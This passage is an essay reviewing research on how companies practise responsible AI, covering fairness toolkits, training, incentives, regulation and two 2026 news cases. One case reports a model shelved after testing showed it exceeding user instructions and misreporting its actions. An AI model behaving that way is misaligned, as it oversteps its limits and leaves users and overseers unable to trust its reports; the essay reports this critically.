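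Suppose a company has 40 product teams and 20 of them take a fairness course. Later, 15 of those 20 teams catch a serious bias problem before launch, compared with five of the other 20. The course may not have caused the difference, even if the people who took it sincerely say it worked. If the managers who signed their teams up already cared about fairness, those teams might have caught the same 15 problems anyway. The company could find out by choosing at random which teams take the course first.

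Deng and colleagues don't say which two studies ran experiments or what they found. In an older experiment, McNamara and colleagues (2018) gave professional software engineers and computer science students 11 scenarios that called for an ethical decision. Reading the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had almost no effect on what people decided. This result supports Schaich Borg's doubts about principles and shows why such experiments are worth running, though the study concerned software in general and didn't test toolkits or training.

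The reviewers have a stake in the subject. Five of the nine work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft makes Fairlearn, one of the toolkits whose growing use they report. All nine have published papers that qualify for the review, and the team began its search with 45 papers it already knew. They are well placed to judge this literature, but they are partly judging their own work. Many of their findings are unflattering to technology companies, which is somewhat reassuring.

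### What has improved

In studies from 2019 to 2022, researchers often met developers who hadn't considered fairness or explainability relevant to their jobs until the study began. Some believed their work raised no ethical issues. Since about 2023, researchers have more often found that practitioners can explain why responsible AI matters, even when working on it isn't their job.

Emmanuelle Vaast provides some of the best evidence of this change. She interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Because she interviewed the same people both times, the shift can't be due to a change in who took part, which is a risk in most comparisons over time. But the group was small, and they described a change in attitudes, which could happen without any change in products.

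Companies have also created jobs for specialists such as responsible AI engineers, designers and policy analysts. Fairness testing used to depend on individual enthusiasts or follow a public scandal. Some developers found biases "by happenstance", and some organisations told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for problems. In more recent studies, some specialists have a regular procedure for fairness tests, and some teams consider bias while still deciding what the system should do.

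Before 2022, many study participants had never heard of the fairness toolkits that researchers showed them. Since 2023, researchers have found practitioners adapting such toolkits to their own work and using them to audit products. Staff once documented their ethics work voluntarily, if at all, but good documentation now counts towards some practitioners' key performance indicators.

Some of this improvement may reflect whom researchers now interview. Suppose a company has 1,000 people working on AI, including 20 in its first responsible AI jobs. A researcher interviews 15 of these specialists and five ordinary engineers. If all the specialists test for fairness and nobody else does, 75% of the interviewees test for fairness, compared with 2% of the staff.

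Recruitment is unlikely to explain everything, since Vaast found a shift among the same people. Schaich Borg's claim that tools had little impact fits the studies from around 2021 well. It fits the later ones less well, at least if impact means that practitioners use the tools. The later studies give mixed signs about whether the tools improve the products.

### What has not

More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. This figure counts studies, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect the work. But the complaint appears in studies from both 2019 and 2025, which suggests that the new jobs and procedures haven't solved the problem.

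Practitioners say responsible AI teams are understaffed and work to timetables and budgets that product teams set. Leaders often resist when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some employees burn out because they take on tasks well beyond their formal role, and others choose projects with better resources. Responsible AI work is even harder for start-ups, because they are trying to survive and rarely have a dedicated team.

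More than 120 studies also report a lack of knowledge or training, even among people whose job is responsible AI. Interviewers have repeatedly found that practitioners who want to use fairness toolkits don't understand the difference between disparate impact and equal opportunity. These two measures disagreed about the bank's model. Disparate impact compares the groups' overall approval rates, and equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who would repay.

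People who don't understand a toolkit can do harm with it. In a 2022 study that Deng led, some participants tried to remove bias by deleting sensitive information such as sex from the data. That would not have helped the women in the CV example, because the model would still have marked them down for career breaks. Agathe Balayn, another of the reviewers, found in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. The bank's engineer could do this by reporting the measure that shows no gap and leaving out the 14-point difference.

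Tools meant to explain a model's decisions can also mislead. In a 2020 study, data scientists placed too much trust in charts they didn't fully understand, and rationalised suspicious behaviour by the model. Studies published between 2023 and 2025 found the same pattern. Wider use of toolkits is therefore a poor measure of progress on its own, because some new users will become more confident in a bad model.

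More than 100 studies report that guidance is too abstract to apply. In 2024, Jacques Bughin published a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. Their organisations struggled to apply guidelines from the big technology companies, largely because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of building an AI system. Executives have some reason to make their companies look good, so their admission of difficulty is fairly believable.

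General guidance also has to fit very different kinds of work. Healthcare developers want tools that account for clinical guidelines. Lenders must follow fair lending rules and face limits on collecting the demographic data that fairness tests need. A toolkit that ignores those limits may be unusable in a bank, however good its measures are.

Nineteen of the 161 studies proposed something for a particular application, industry or stage of development. In one, researchers worked with ten practitioners to design Farsight, a tool that helps people think about possible harms while building an early prototype with a language model. This is close to what Schaich Borg wants from Translational Ethical AI, though she would start with tools that already exist. Practitioners praised some of the new designs, but we can't tell from their praise whether products became safer or fairer.

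### Training, incentives and early review

These findings support Schaich Borg's recommendation of training. They also support her doubts about isolated online modules, since practitioners describe learning from mentors, colleagues and communities at work. Her idea of starting with product managers looks sensible too, because many told researchers they felt unprepared to turn a general policy into instructions that a technical team could follow.

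Moral systems thinking would close only part of the gap, however. Someone who can persuade a sales director to delay a launch may still not know what the fairness metric "equal opportunity" measures. Given the mistakes with toolkits, practitioners need ordinary technical teaching as well as the practice in handling moral conflict that she emphasises.

Training also does little for people who already know what to do. In two recent studies, practitioners said they could have analyzed bias more deeply, but unreasonable deadlines had limited them to superficial checks. If a company can make only one change, it should probably give its existing specialists enough time to finish their tests rather than train more people to run them.

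Low priority is also a reason to change incentives. Deng and colleagues report that performance indicators for documentation have motivated people to keep doing a laborious job. This is the closest evidence in the review to a test of Schaich Borg's "Moral AI KPIs", and it is encouraging but limited. Documentation is unusually easy to reward because a manager can see whether a document exists, but a company could reward completed forms without changing its models. Other practitioners worry that documentation will become a compliance exercise.

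Several lines of evidence support her advice to review projects early. Deng and colleagues report that responsible AI work can fail when teams leave it until just before launch, or even after it. Companies also tend to consult users only after settling the main features, when users can find faults but have little say over the design.

Early review needs different methods from late review. A company can't follow Schaich Borg's advice just by moving its existing fairness test to the start of a project, because most fairness toolkits measure a model's output and there is no model yet. The team can discuss whether to build the product, which data to collect and whom a mistake would hurt, but the toolkits offer little help with these questions.

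### Regulation and profit as motives

Practitioners also told researchers how they persuade reluctant leaders. Many point to regulation, because it makes ethics work a condition of doing business. Practitioners in Europe often say they first learned about the subject through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Four studies asked practitioners to compare ethical concerns, and privacy came first in all of them. Deng and colleagues connect this result to the influence of privacy law.

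Companies have written policies, created jobs and set aside money because they expect new rules. This supports Schaich Borg's view that there is no chance of success without regulation. It also makes the slowness of lawmaking, which she complains about, less of a problem than it sounds, because a company may prepare for a law years before it takes effect.

Regulation has a weaker record in the industries that have had it longest. A few studies found that companies in finance, human resources and healthcare, which already have privacy and anti-discrimination laws, often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. Deng and colleagues want regulators to ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. Companies would find this harder to satisfy with a standard form, but regulators would need skilled staff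 to judge the answers.

Practitioners also argue that responsible AI protects a company's reputation and avoids later legal costs. Schaich Borg opens her advice to leaders with much the same argument. According to several studies in the review, relying too heavily on the profit argument can reduce ethics to branding, where a company adopts a fairness tool for publicity without addressing the harm.

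The profit argument also fails when repairs cost more than they save. Suppose the bank expects its lending model to cost it $2 million in bad publicity. It has a financial reason to spend $1 million on repairs but not $3 million, and no financial reason to repair a fault that outsiders are unlikely to notice. Someone who has persuaded the bank to care about fairness only because it is profitable will have few arguments left for making those repairs.

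Customer demand is a more immediate commercial motive. Some teams got support for explainability work once customers asked for it. This demand helps most when the customer is also the person at risk.

### Two kinds of decoupling

Horneber (2025), in *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, distinguishes two ways a company's policy can fail. The distinction comes from neo-institutional theory, which studies how outside expectations shape organisations. In policy-practice decoupling, a company adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means-end decoupling, it carries out the policy but doesn't achieve the policy's aim.

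The bank is an example of policy-practice decoupling, because it promised to avoid reinforcing bias and then launched the model unchanged. The shortcut in the CV example is means-end decoupling, because it met the company's target without getting the eight strong women an interview.

The bank needs someone with the authority and time to act on its principle, while the CV company needs a better measure. Stricter enforcement of its current measure would only make the shortcut more attractive.

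Most of the improvements since 2023 are in policy-practice decoupling, with more companies now doing some of what their policies promise. Means-end decoupling is harder to detect by interviewing staff. An engineer can report that the company runs fairness tests but probably doesn't know what happened to the applicants its product rejected. The interview studies could therefore make companies seem to be solving the problem when they have moved from one kind of failure to the other.

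Horneber also argues that practitioners can advance responsible AI or hold it back. Schaich Borg mostly describes employees who want to act ethically and need their leaders' support. The developers who saw no ethical issues in their work don't fit that description, and a reporting channel will do little if nobody on a team sees an ethical issue.

### Two cases from 2026

Deng and colleagues found few studies of generative AI and call for research inside the companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. For now, news reports offer some evidence about these companies.

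In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision. Testing showed that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

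The OpenAI case shows that a leading company can let internal tests stop a launch shortly before the planned date, despite the commercial pressure that practitioners describe. Patent and repository counts would not have captured this decision. But one case doesn't show how often this happens. To learn that, we would need to know how many models OpenAI tested and whether it released others with similar problems.

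It also doesn't show that OpenAI would put ethics ahead of profit. Customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions, so safety and commercial interest both favoured holding this one back. A harder test would be whether OpenAI would hold back a profitable model that served its customers well but harmed other people.

Schaich Borg advises early review. At the start of a project, a team can discuss the risk of such behaviour, but it can't observe the behaviour until there is a model to test. Companies need reviews at both stages, and the later one is useful only if it can still stop the launch.

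In the second case, six companies agreed to a set of deadlines in December 2026 after meeting the Trump administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the same date.

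Meta's promise is more specific than most ethical AI principles, such as "Avoid creating or reinforcing AI bias", because it includes dates. Outsiders can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor, and publishing the dates makes missing them more embarrassing. But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Both kinds of decoupling could still occur. A company could hire an auditor but give them too little access to do the job, or it could release the model unchanged even after a good audit. Deng and colleagues warn that outside evaluators aren't truly independent when a company pays for the assessment and controls its terms.

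Meeting the December deadline will therefore show only that the companies hired auditors. The auditors' contracts and reports would be better evidence, if the companies publish them. The contracts would show whether an auditor could examine unreleased models and publish criticism without the company's approval. The reports could show whether the company changed or delayed a model because of the auditor's findings.
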